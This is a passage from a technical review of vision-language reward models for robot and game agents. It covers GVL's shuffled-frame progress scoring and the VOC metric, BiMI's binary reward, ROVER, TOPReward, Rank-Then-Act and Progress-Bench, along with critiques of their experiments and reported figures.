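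The paper attributes both faults to cosine similarity, but cosine similarity only compares the embeddings the encoder produces. If the encoder placed the red and blue pills far apart, cosine similarity would separate them too. The researchers did not try another measure on the same embeddings, so either the encoder or the similarity measure could be at fault.

A simplified calculation shows how the two could combine. Suppose that a and b are the embeddings of two subtasks, each of length 1, that the embedding of the whole task is their sum, and that video and text agree perfectly. The order then makes no difference, since a + b equals b + a. A video of the first subtask alone gets

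a · (a + b) / ‖a + b‖ = √( (1 + ρ) / 2 )

where ρ is the cosine between the two subtasks. If they have nothing in common, ρ is 0 and half the task scores 0.71. If they share a setting and some of their words, so that ρ is 0.6, it scores 0.89, while the whole task scores 1. Real encoders don't simply add their inputs, but any encoder that comes close to doing so will overpay the first half.

The size of the error also depends on the score's purpose. Huang and colleagues expect a low score for every edited pair, because none of them fulfils the instruction. But a progress reward should give a half-finished task about 0.5, so 0 and 0.9 would both be wrong.

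### Rewards in the wrong places

Agents trained with learned rewards from Pixl2R or ELLM- scored lower in every game than agents trained on the game's own reward alone, though the difference for ELLM- in Montezuma's Revenge was tiny. The score is a form of geometric mean over the success rates of the individual instructions. On average, Pixl2R and ELLM- did 49% and 41% worse, respectively, than DEIR, which ignores instructions and rewards the agent for seeing new things.

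A map of rewards in Montezuma's Revenge shows that agents collected them across much of the room, including places where the character falls off a cliff. For the other two games, the researchers counted how many steps before or after reaching the goal the agent got its reward. They treated an early reward as a false positive, a reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a late one as a false negative, a success that the model failed to recognise. By this count, a perfect progress reward would produce many false positives, because it is meant to give some reward before the agent reaches the goal.

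Huang and colleagues stress that an agent can do badly even when the reward model's precision on test pairs is 0.98, meaning that only 2% of its rewards are false. That precision may be overstated. Together with the reported recall of 0.97, it implies an F1 score of about 0.98, but the paper reports 0.85, so it either averages these measures in different ways or contains an error. Their explanation for the agent's poor performance is still plausible. The test pairs come from expert play, and an agent in training gets into situations that experts avoid.

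Some of the damage may also come from how the rewards were assigned. The original models add up the similarity at each step until the total for one instruction reaches 2.0, then move on to the next instruction. An agent with a steady similarity of 0.25 would reach that total in eight steps without following the instruction. In Crafter, the fixed instructions were also a handicap because they didn't cover what to do when a zombie attacks.

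### The argument that false positives do more harm

Earlier researchers had mostly blamed false negatives when training on such rewards failed. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives are worse, and they borrow a theorem from *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to show why. The theorem concerns an agent that receives, on top of the task's own reward, a guess h(s) at how valuable each state s is. The agent's shortfall from the best possible policy then splits into two parts:

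V* − V^π = Regret + Bias

V* is the best achievable return from the start and V^π is what the policy π achieves. Regret measures how far the policy is from solving the task with the added guesses. Bias is the loss that comes from having changed the task by adding them. Huang and colleagues split the bias again, into a term B₁ for underestimates and a term B₂ that grows with

E_π[ Σ γ^(t−1) ( h(s_t) − Ṽ(s_t) ) ]

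Here Ṽ(s) is the best achievable value of state s in the changed task, and the average is over the states the policy visits. If h is pessimistic, meaning it never exceeds Ṽ, no term of the sum is positive and the bias is at most B₁. A single overestimated state breaks this condition. The policy then learns to visit that state more often, which makes the sum larger and may lead it to other overestimated states. Because of this feedback loop, B₂ has no simple upper bound.

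Without a bound, the harm could be large, but this doesn't show that it usually exceeds the harm from false negatives. The distinction itself is also a problem because, under the 2021 theorem, adding the same constant to every h(s) changes neither regret nor bias, so only the relative values of states matter. A guess that is 0.1 too high in one place is therefore equivalent to one that is right there and 0.1 too low everywhere else. Subtracting a large enough constant makes any bounded guess pessimistic without changing what the agent learns. The theorem does support the narrower claim that ranking a bad state above a good one is dangerous.

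Huang and colleagues add the similarity score itself to the reward at every step, so an agent can keep collecting reward by staying in a state whose score is too high. Rewarding changes in the score, as in the block-and-bowl example, would prevent this. They note that the discounted form of this reward, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

In an earlier version of the argument, Huang and colleagues assumed that any partly correct run is unacceptable and that rewarding one is a false positive. They have since marked this proof as deprecated because a reviewer found it problematic. The assumption makes sense for switching off a machine before repairing it, where doing half the job can be worse than doing nothing. It makes less sense for fetching a tool, which the agent has to do at some point anyway.

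### Adding the errors on purpose

To compare false negatives with false positives, the researchers built a reward from the game's internal state, so that they could control its mistakes. One version missed x% of the places that deserved a reward. The other missed none of them, but also gave a reward of 0.1, once each, at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more.

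The two versions did not distort the reward equally, however. On a map with 1,000 locations and ten subgoals worth 1 point each, the first version at 20% withholds 2 points the agent has earned, while the second offers up to 20 points it hasn't. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can outweigh a few missing ones, which is a realistic concern if similarity scores are as scattered as the Montezuma map suggests.

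A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with the exit door as the goal. Most agents also received RND, an exploration bonus for unfamiliar scenes. Learning speed in the table is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so higher values mean faster learning.

| Reward added to the game's own | Learning speed | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
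| Exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| Bonus and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| Bonus and instruction reward that also pays near misses | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Bonus and instruction reward that ignores order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

The near-miss reward gave the agent a small amount whenever it came within a certain radius of a target, even while falling off a cliff. The reward that ignored order credited any instruction followed, at any time. Agents trained on it kept trying to follow the last instruction, "walk left to the door", without the key that opens it. Correctly rewarding one part of the task thus kept them from doing the rest, and the exploration bonus seldom overcame this.

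Huang and colleagues treat the exploration bonus on its own as the case where the reward model misses every success. Since it did better than both faulty rewards, they conclude that false positives are worse than false negatives. But the first and third rows are evidence against this, because without the bonus, agents reached the goal only when they had the instruction reward. Missing every success then meant complete failure. False negatives did little harm in this game because the bonus gave the agent another way to find the door. The researchers do not report a run with false positives and no bonus, which would complete the comparison.

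### A reward that pays once

BiMI, short for binary mutual information, is the repair that Huang and colleagues propose. It replaces the graded similarity with a yes or no and lowers the reward for instructions that seem to succeed too often:

R = max( 1[similarity ≥ q] − p, 0 )

The bracket is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The researchers set q so that about 90% of the correct pairs in a calibration set pass. The quantity p is the share of steps at which the agent's recent behaviour passed for that instruction. If "climb the ladder" passes on 30% of steps regardless of what the agent is doing, another pass earns a reward of only 0.7. After one pass the model moves on to the next instruction, so the agent can't collect rewards for staying in one place. The table shows the scores with Pixl2R.

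| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| DEIR exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.6 | 19.8 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, binary only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.8 | 11.0 |

The paper reports an average gain of 44.5% over the original rewards across both models and all three games, but nearly all of it comes from Minigrid. In the other two games the average change was about −2%, with small gains in Montezuma's Revenge and losses in Crafter, where the frequency term penalises agents for drinking water repeatedly, as the game requires. The best result came from combining BiMI with DEIR in Montezuma's Revenge, which beat DEIR alone by more than half. Since BiMI changes both the threshold and the way rewards accumulate,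 it's hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from fewer false positives.

BiMI also doesn't solve the problem of partial completion. Its threshold guarantees that most correct pairs pass, but it can't reject an incomplete one that scores just as high. A half-finished task gets either the full reward or nothing, depending on whether its score passes the threshold, so the agent never learns that it is halfway. This can slow training even when the threshold works, as there is evidence that graded rewards train policies faster than binary ones.

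### Later evidence on the two kinds of error

The edited-pair tests appear to have had no direct replication or rebuttal in 2025 or 2026, but some newer work supports the concern about false positives. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using only the rewards of a prompted VLM. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the VLM often reported success too early. *VLAW* (2026) used a remedy similar to BiMI's threshold. Its reward model predicted success too often when asked for a plain yes or no, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success only if the model's probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 attempts that they labelled by hand.

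The claim that false positives are the worse error has less support. *RoboReward* (2026), which benchmarks reward models for robots, treats both errors as harmful because false positives reinforce wrong behaviour and false negatives weaken the signal from successes. Outside robotics, *TinyV* (2025) found that language models learned mathematics faster and reached a higher final level when a second check accepted correct answers that the grader had rejected. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs that earned a reward in training but failed stricter tests. Only about 48% (uncertainty range 36% to 60%) were verifiably wrong, and the others included sound programs that a faulty test had rejected. A count of false positives therefore depends on the accuracy of the tests used to identify them.

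*Position* (2026), a paper on reward models for robots, attributes the models' overly high scores to training data that consist mostly of successes. Giving such models videos of real robot failures as examples led to fewer serious false positives than describing bad behaviour in words. Edited successes are easier to produce, but Huang and colleagues had already included them in fine-tuning, and their models still gave high scores to the edited pairs.

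## Putting shuffled frames in order: Generative Value Learning

Huang and colleagues reordered videos to test a reward model, whereas Generative Value Learning (GVL), which Ma and colleagues published in November 2024, reorders them as part of the scoring. This prevents the model from inferring progress from a frame's position in the video. GVL needs no training. It queries a general VLM (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in the original experiments) and turns the answers into a progress curve.

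### From thirty frames to a curve

GVL first reduces the video to 30 frames, whatever its length. The prompt gives the task and the first frame, which is labelled as 0% complete. The other frames follow in random order, with a note that they are shuffled. For each frame, the model writes a short description and then estimates the percentage of the task that is complete, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The software puts the frames back in order, and VOC measures how well the order of the scores matches the order in time.

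Suppose the model sees frames 4, 2, 5 and 3 of a five-frame video and answers 60, 20, 100 and 45. In frame order, the answers are 20, 45, 60 and 100, so the VOC is 1. If the model had swapped its answers for frames 3 and 4, the VOC would be 0.8.

The first frame stays in place as an anchor because many videos make sense in both directions. For example, a video of a drawer opening looks like a drawer closing when played in reverse. In principle, the instruction is enough to determine the direction, but the anchor lets a model determine it without understanding the instruction. The anchor also makes a shortcut possible, since a model could rank the frames by how much they differ from the first one.

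The model gives its answers one after another, with all the frames and its earlier answers in view. On part of RT-1, a large set of demonstrations by people steering a robot, GVL got an average VOC of 0.74. When the researchers asked about each frame separately, the average fell to −0.08, no better than a random order. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that a VLM compared two pictures better than it graded one. The drawback of showing the frames together is that the percentages become relative to the rest of the video. Ma and colleagues remark that a model is unlikely to answer 50% for a frame if it has already given 50% to another. The same tendency could spread the frames of a failed attempt over much of the scale.

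### Why ordered frames draw rising scores

When the model sees frames in their true order, it tends to return steadily rising progress values, whatever the video shows. Ma and colleagues ran GVL without shuffling and found that the curves followed a few nearly straight lines. Successful and failed attempts received similar VOC scores, and so did videos paired with the wrong task description.

They hypothesize that VLMs learn to use chronology as a cue because they are trained on ordered video for captioning and question answering. Most videos of a task show it being completed, so a model estimating percent completion at frame 20 of 30 can do well by answering about 67 without examining the image. Later work on video models found the same bias toward progress outside robotics. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) describes a construction time-lapse played backwards, so that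 the building comes apart, and reports that the models still answered that it was "being constructed".

Playing a robot video backwards is also a simple check on a progress score, because the score should then fall. In one comparison in *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got a VOC of 91 out of 100 on videos played forwards and only 15 on the reversed ones, where a high mark requires falling scores. The bias has thus outlived the models that Ma and colleagues tested. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two directions in one number:

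VOC-F1 = 2 · VOC · VROC / (VOC + VROC)

VROC is the correlation on the reversed video. The formula fails for a clock, the case it should detect, because a clock scores 1 forwards and −1 backwards, which makes the denominator zero.

### A thousand robot videos

Ma and colleagues applied GVL to 20 videos from each of the 50 academic robot datasets in Open X-Embodiment. Most of the 1,000 VOC scores were positive, but the average score differed widely between datasets.

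| Dataset | How the data came about | Average VOC |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | People steering a robot | 0.74 |
| Dobb-E | People steering a robot | 0.53 |
| Bridge | People steering a robot | 0.51 |
| QT-Opt | Autonomous collection | 0.19 |
| DROID | Household tasks, many with poor camera views | −0.01 |
| RoboNet | Autonomous collection | −0.85 |

The researchers read these averages as a measure of data quality. People steering a robot in front of a fairly fixed camera produce smooth runs, while scripted or random motion produces videos with no clear direction. They found that many camera angles in DROID hid the arm or the object. DROID's low score is also consistent with earlier work, in which a robot policy improved when its developers left DROID out of the training data.

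RoboNet's average VOC of −0.85 with Gemini needs a different explanation. Aimless motion should give a VOC near 0, because the model has nothing to sort by, whereas −0.85 would mean that it put the frames almost exactly backwards. Failed answers are a more likely cause, since the appendix shows that refusals and answers in the wrong format appear as −1. Seventeen such failures and three random orders among 20 videos would average about −0.85. With GPT-4o, the same dataset got 0.24. Another dataset got exactly −1 with both models, which is hard to explain unless all 20 answers were unusable. An average VOC therefore mixes how well the model orders frames with how often it gives a usable answer.

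A harder test used 250 household tasks, such as folding a dress and taking three gears off a board, on ALOHA, a two-armed robot. Over 500 demonstrations, the median VOC was only 0.12. It rose to 0.37 when the prompt also contained one shuffled demonstration of the same task with the correct percentages, meaning how much of the video had elapsed at each frame. The share of positive scores rose from just over 60% to 90%. Examples of people doing the task by hand also helped, and examples of unrelated tasks helped to a lesser extent. Ma and colleagues suggest that an unrelated example still shows the output format and a general notion of progress. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-formed answers.

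### When resemblance is enough

The comparison method was LIV, the similarity reward described earlier that gave noisy curves on simulated tasks. In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP further on about 90,000 clips of people working in kitchens. They trained it to match each clip's last frame to the clip's description, and to treat a frame's similarity to the last frame as a value that should rise as the person gets closer to finishing. At test time, the goal can be text or a picture.

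LIV's ordering of the Open X-Embodiment frames was close to random with text goals but good with picture goals, where GVL was only slightly better. One possible reason is that, in the final version of LIV's training, the part meant to make values rise used only pictures as goals, while text was matched only to the finished scene.

Ma and colleagues give a simpler reason why picture goals are easy. The goal picture was the last frame of the same video, so its similarity to itself is 1 and the curve always peaks at the end. The frames just before it show the arm almost in its final position, under the same light and from the same angle, and earlier frames usually differ more. Ranking the frames by visual similarity therefore puts them roughly in order, without any information about the task.

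Similarity to the last frame would rise through a failed run much as it would through a successful one. If a robot sets a block down beside the bowl and withdraws, the last frame shows the block on the table and the arm at rest, and that picture becomes the goal. Similarity would not be guaranteed to rise if the goal picture came from a different, successful run, though the arm's position could still dominate the comparison. GVL used the same last frames as goals for datasets without written instructions, so this could explain part of its result.

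### Using the order to find successes

Ma and colleagues also used VOC to detect success, counting an attempt as successful if its VOC exceeded 0.5. They reasoned that failed attempts contain repeated and irregular movements, which make the frames hard to put back in order.

To test this, they ran policies that succeeded about half the time on six simulated two-armed tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each. The detector classified 71% of attempts correctly, and 75% with one example in the prompt. Asking the VLM directly whether the attempt had succeeded gave the correct answer 62% of the time. With the example, 85% of the attempts that GVL accepted were real successes, compared with 33% for the direct question. The 33% figure cannot come from a single pool with equal numbers of successes and failures, because at the reported recall of 0.73 the direct question would have accepted more failed attempts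 than the pool contained. The table may average over tasks with different success rates, so the comparison is approximate.

The detector uses only the order of the scores, so a video whose scores rise from 0 to 60 passes as easily as one whose scores rise to 100. In the block-and-bowl example, even perfectly accurate scores would give the near miss a VOC of about 0.85, and the detector would accept it. The method can work when failures look clumsy, as those of a half-trained policy often do. It cannot detect a smooth failure, and it may reject a successful attempt in which the robot drops the block, picks it up again and completes the task.

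Even so, policies trained by imitation on the attempts that GVL accepted did better than policies trained on all attempts, at every threshold the researchers tried. Filtering by the direct question often made performance worse.

A further experiment used the percentages to weight individual moments in human demonstrations on the real ALOHA robot. Each step received the weight

w = exp( τ · (vₖ₊₁ − vₖ) )

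where v is GVL's score and τ sets how strongly the weights differ. The policy thus imitates steps more closely if the score rises after them. All the demonstrations were successes. The table shows successes out of ten, with credit for partial success where the number is not whole.

| Task | Average VOC | Weighted by GVL | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 7 | 5 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
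| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 7 | 6 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 4.67 | 7 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 4 | 6 |

Weighting helped on four tasks and hurt on two, and the average rose only from 5.4 to 5.7. The gain from weighting correlates with VOC at about 0.82, and the two losses were on the tasks with the lowest VOC, where the overhead camera showed too little detail. Seven tasks with ten trials each is a small sample, but the results suggest that a low VOC can indicate scores too noisy to train on.

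### What a high VOC establishes

Shuffling the frames rules out a scorer that ignores the images and raises its score with each frame, because a frame's position no longer indicates when it occurred. A high VOC on shuffled frames therefore shows that visible cues in the frames change in a consistent direction, and that the model can use these cues to order the frames.

The cues a model uses to order frames need not be conditions of the task. A model could sort the six frames of the near miss by the arm's position alone and get a VOC of 1, even if it couldn't judge whether a condition holds.

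Ma and colleagues tested whether the instruction matters by pairing the videos of 13 ALOHA tasks with the descriptions of all 13. For nine of the tasks, VOC was highest with the matching description. In many mismatched cases, the model gave no answer because the frames were unrelated to the text. This shows that GVL's output depends partly on the task description. It is weaker evidence that GVL tracks progress, since a model can recognize that a video shows a laptop rather than a dress without detecting whether the laptop is shut.

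A low VOC is even harder to interpret. The robot may have failed or succeeded on its second try, the task may be repetitive, like wiping, or the camera may face the wrong way. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) points out that accurate scores can also produce a low VOC, because the metric can penalise a correctly predicted drop in progress. This ambiguity does little harm when sorting data if a person looks at the flagged videos.

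### Open models and fine assembly

Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) repeated the method in *OpenGVL* with newer models and models that anyone can download. They used 15 shuffled frames per video and 50 videos from each of four datasets. They had first tested the commercial models on ordered frames and found the same overreliance on order.

On the easiest dataset, which shows a robot opening doors, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a VOC of 0.92 without examples and the best open model reached 0.64. Gemini scored 0.56, 0.33 and 0.41 on the other three. The paper puts open models at about 60% to 70% of the commercial models' performance. That is fair for some datasets, but on the fourth the best open model scored 0.10, about a fifth of GPT-4o's 0.53. Model size also mattered, as the smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, scored about 0 on every dataset and the 32-billion-parameter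 version reached 0.53 on door opening.

Two further datasets show a person and a pair of robot arms assembling electronics to sub-millimetre precision. The researchers keep these datasets private so that no model can train on them. Without examples, the models did no better than chance. With two examples, most VOC scores were still only 0.1 to 0.3. The decisive change here may be a connector moving by less than a pixel, so the models have little to sort the frames by.

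Budzianowski and colleagues call a high VOC necessary but not sufficient, and mainly use the method to find bad data in public collections. In one dataset, a toy excavator has to "dig grass and dump in dump truck". The scores often fell where they should have risen, because the instruction doesn't specify how much grass is enough. In another dataset of 150 recordings, only one had a curve that rose and fell while the others climbed, and it turned out to be a bad example. These are good uses for a score whose meaning is uncertain, because the user only needs to know which videos to check.

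### Videos that go wrong

*ROVER* (Schroeder, Biza and colleagues, 2025) tested GVL on videos with known setbacks. The researchers inserted random actions into successful demonstrations from a simulated kitchen, after which the robot either recovered or stopped. This gave 543 videos of 27 tasks, from nearly perfect runs to complete failures. The simulator supplied the true progress at each frame, computed from the distances between gripper, object and destination.

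On the nearly perfect runs, scores from both GVL and an unshuffled version had a correlation with true progress of around 0.5 or more in most groups of tasks. On incomplete runs, both fell well behind. A second measurement suggests why. True progress correlates less with frame number as a video contains more bad moments, but the correlation between GVL's scores and frame number stayed about the same.

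This result counts against the idea that shuffling removes the dependence on time. GVL had no frame numbers, so it must have recovered the order from the pictures and then given later frames higher scores even where the robot had achieved nothing. The result also conflicts with the original success-detection test, in which failures got VOC scores across the whole range. But the failures in the two tests differ, since a random detour in an otherwise expert run leaves most frames in a recognisable order, while a weak policy may fumble in one place until time runs out.

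The descriptions that GVL writes before giving each percentage support the same conclusion. Schroeder and colleagues had a language model use these descriptions to answer questions such as "did the robot pick up the mug?" The answers caught nearly every event that happened, but only 20% to 50% of the events they reported were real. The VLM seems to have described the steps that the task calls for, whether or not the robot took them. Errors were most common when the robot was performing badly and when the input included more than ten frames.

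ROVER, their alternative, shows the model three frames at a time: the first frame of the current subtask, the previous frame and the new one. The model can split a task into subtasks, such as grasping a mug and then placing it, and starts a fresh line of reasoning for each. Although the frames arrive in their true order, ROVER's scores followed true progress better than GVL's, and they correlated less with the frame number on bad runs, as they should. The short window alone accounted for much of the improvement. On short tasks, a version without subtasks matched or beat GVL.

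The ground-truth formula rescales the distances within each subtask by the smallest and largest values in that run, so a failed run's closest approach counts as full progress on the subtask. Because correlation ignores scale, it can still show whether the scores rise and fall at the right times, but it can't show whether a failed run ends with a suitably low score.

Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the Open X-Embodiment test. With the same Gemini model, GVL's progress estimates for DROID again had an average correlation with time of about 0, while ROVER's averaged 0.55, which means many DROID videos are easier to follow than their VOC implied. But the test treats the frame number as the true measure of progress, and ROVER receives the frames in order, so some of its lead may come from the bias toward rising scores that shuffling is meant to prevent.

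### Reading a probability instead of a number

GVL asks a lot of a model besides understanding the video. It has to keep track of 30 shuffled pictures, follow a format and write sensible numbers. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that open models fail at these chores and not at seeing. Their method shows the model the video up to time t, with the statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and reads off how probable the model finds the word "True" as the next word:

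rₜ = log P( "True" | frames 1 to t, instruction )

The model generates no text. The researchers repeat this process for longer and longer stretches of the video to get a curve, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1 within each video when they compute VOC. The table gives the average VOC on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment and on the successful runs of ManiRewardBench, the researchers' own collection of real-robot tasks. Robometer is the trained reward model from the start of the report.

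| Method | Model | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| GVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | – |
| TOPReward | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | – |
| Robometer | Own model, 4 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Changing the question roughly tripled or quadrupled VOC with the same open model. Gemini did worse with the new method, perhaps because its interface wraps every prompt in a chat format. Adding such a format to the Qwen model's prompts cut its VOC from 0.95 to 0.50 on three of the robots, so the score depends heavily on details unrelated to the robot.

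The comparison isn't quite like for like, because TOPReward doesn't shuffle the frames. It scores progressively longer stretches of the video in order, so a model that expects tasks to get done could become more confident simply as the video goes on. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that VOC cannot show whether the score depends on the instruction, and test this separately. For 150 successful videos, the average final log probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with the wrong one, equivalent to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%.

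The score evidently depends on the instruction. But a score that combined a term for whether the video matches the instruction with a term that grows with time would also pass this test and get a high VOC. Failed attempts at the right task are a better check. On 150 successes and 129 failures, TOPReward ranked a random success above a random failure 94% of the time with the smaller Qwen model and 97% with a larger one. GVL's VOC did so 73% of the time. TOPReward's figures come from a special success score, which adds the rise in confidence from beginning to end to the answer to a yes-or-no question about the whole video. They show that the model can often recognise a failure, but it is unclear how much the progress curve contributes. Liang and colleagues, who later tested both methods on runs that include failures, found that reward models' moment-by-moment scores generally follow the course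 of a run more closely than its task state.

On six tasks with a real arm, imitation learning with demonstrations weighted by TOPReward beat plain imitation every time, and the total score rose from 28.7 to 40.7 out of 60. The weights grow with the rise in TOPReward's score, much as in GVL's experiment. The same limit applies, because the policy copies human demonstrations and never searches for behaviour that the model wrongly scores highly.

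### Rewarding order itself

*Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy to do that search. It first trains a VLM to put shuffled clips of expert play in order, with the rank correlation as the training reward. It then freezes the VLM and lets an agent play. Every 15 steps, the method takes the agent's last 15 frames, keeps the oldest as the anchor and shuffles the rest. The VLM ranks the shuffled frames, and the agent's only reward is the correlation between that ranking and the true order, averaged over two shuffles. The agent is therefore trained to maximise VOC, which was previously used to measure the scorer.

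Most of the tests used Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle in which a wrong move can lead to a dead end, and the opening of the platform game Kirby. Rank2Reward, one of the comparison methods, also learns from the order of video frames but trains a separate model for each task. The table gives success rates averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Catrap level 2 | Catrap level 4 | Catrap level 6 | Kirby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
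| GVL, untrained VLM | 47% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| CLIP similarity | 40% | 16% | 8% | 0% |
| Rank2Reward | 60% | 20% | 13% | – |
| Success only | 50% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Rank-Then-Act | 100% | 72% | 32% | 7% |

Rewarding order worked better than rewarding success on the puzzle. This is plausible because successes are rare at first, while the order reward arrives every 15 steps. On Kirby, the success reward was clearly better.

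Even when the scorer was trained on videos of a simulated robot arm instead of the game, agents using its reward solved level 4 in 87% of runs and level 6 in 53%. The robot arm and the Game Boy puzzle share no task conditions, but in both, purposeful behaviour changes the scene without returning it to an earlier state. Since aimless play in the puzzle means walking back and forth, rewarding this kind of change may be most of what the agent needs.

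It can also mislead. A scorer trained on a different level gave 0.66 to a run in which the character walked steadily into a dead end. Maksyuta and colleagues report that, on Meta-World's simulated robot tasks, the scorer sometimes gave high marks to plausible movements that achieved nothing. On these tasks, the method did worse than versions that also rewarded resemblance to expert behaviour.

In the clearest demonstration, which involved no agent, the researchers joined forward and reversed pieces of expert videos, so that the robot repeatedly made progress and undid it, and added up the reward over time. With one-second windows, the total kept climbing through the whole cycle. This is probably because the first frame of each window serves as the anchor. Within one second the arm moves smoothly away from its starting position, and frames that differ more from the first appear to come later,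 whether the arm is opening the door or closing it. With windows of three to five seconds, long enough to include the turning points, the total levelled off or fell. The reward therefore reflected lost progress only when the window also showed that progress being made.

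## Reading progress from one frame or a pair of frames: Progress-Bench and RoboPulse

A model given a whole video, even a shuffled one, can grade each frame by comparing it with the others. While a robot is still working, the later frames don't exist yet, so the model has to judge progress from the partly finished state itself. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this. In Progress-Bench, the model estimates from one picture how much of the task is done. In RoboPulse, it is given two states and judges whether the second is further along.

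### One picture and a demonstration

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*, built Progress-Bench from recordings of people steering robots. It contains 3,325 pictures from 240 runs. With each picture, the model gets a demonstration of the task, either as key frames or as a list of written steps, with the percentage complete at each step. The picture comes from somewhere between two steps, and its label is an interpolation:

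p = pⱼ + δ(pⱼ₊₁ − pⱼ)

Here pⱼ and pⱼ₊₁ are the percentages at the steps before and after the picture, and δ is how far the picture lies between them in the video, from 0 to 1. A picture halfway between the 50% and 75% steps gets 62.5%. The steps mark real stages of the task, but between steps the label simply rises in proportion to time.

Some pictures come from a different camera than the demonstration. For others, the researchers changed an object in the written steps or edited the picture to recolour, replace or remove the object. These have no correct percentage, so the model should answer "n/a".

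In one item, a robot is stacking plates. The model gets the key frames and a picture in which the stack is nearly complete but the arm is still placing a plate. The correct answer is 80%. ProgressLM-3B, which the researchers trained, picked the seventh key frame as the closest match, judged the picture to be slightly earlier in the task, and answered 76%. In an unanswerable item, the demonstration shows a robot stacking a blue block on a pink one, but in the picture the robot holds a white block.

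### Answers that cluster on a few values

The table shows results for some of the 14 models the paper counts. Error is how far the answers are from the correct percentages, so lower is better. Rank correlation is multiplied by 100. It is much like VOC because the correct values rise with time, but here the model judges each picture separately.

| Model | Error, image demonstration | Rank correlation, image demonstration | Error, text demonstration | Rank correlation, text demonstration |
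|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 89.4 | 23.6 | 55.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.0 | 60.0 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2 | 32.8 | 45.9 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 65.2 | −22.3 | 39.5 | 10.3 |
| ProgressLM-3B | 13.8 | 90.1 | 21.2 | 63.9 |

A scorer that always answered 50% would be off by 25 percentage points on average if the correct values were evenly spread. Several models seem to do no better than this, though the comparison is rough because the paper normalises its errors, so the scales may differ somewhat.

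Zhang and colleagues found that most untrained models used only a small part of the scale. Some answered mostly 0% or 100%, some alternated between a few values, and others stayed near 50%. With text demonstrations, the smallest Qwen3-VL model's rank correlation was undefined, which happens when a model gives the same answer throughout a run.

Coarse answers can still be in the right order. Suppose the key frames are at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and a model copies the percentage of the nearest one. Pictures at 10, 35, 60 and 85% then get 0, 25, 50 and 75%, a perfect rank correlation. Used as a reward, this score would jump near the middle of each step and stay flat the rest of the time. Averaged over the whole task, copying would give an error of only about 6 points. The much larger errors in the table suggest that models often misjudge which step the robot has reached, as well as how far it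 has got within the step.

The image version is easier because a model can visually match the picture to key frames from the same run. If the camera is also the same, the arm's position alone nearly identifies the moment. Changing the camera lowered the rank correlation from 73 to 29 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and from 84 to 51 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. GPT-5's correlation stayed at 89, though its error rose from 15 to 21.

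Models can't do this kind of matching with text demonstrations, and even GPT-5 did much worse with them. Written steps describe actions, so the model has to infer the resulting state. In one task, the robot handles the lid of a pot in both the first and the fourth step. To tell these moments apart, the model has to know a condition of the task, namely whether the pumpkin is still in the pot or already on the plate.

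Most models also gave a percentage for unanswerable items. InternVL3.5-38B correctly declined to score relatively many of these, but it also declined to score about 38% of the answerable items.

### What training changed

The researchers first tried to improve the prompt by telling the model to find the closest step in the demonstration, then decide whether the picture came before or after it. With image demonstrations, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's rank correlation from 42 to 72, lowered InternVL3.5-38B's from 57 to 26, and hardly changed GPT-5's.

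They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to follow the same two stages. It first learned from 25,000 examples with explanations written by a larger model that had seen the correct answers. Reinforcement learning on another 20,000 items then rewarded it for the right format, step and percentage. The resulting model, ProgressLM-3B, beat GPT-5 on all four measures in the table, and its answers varied smoothly over the whole scale. It also declined to score 11.7% of the answerable pictures from a changed viewpoint, compared with 1.8% for GPT-5.

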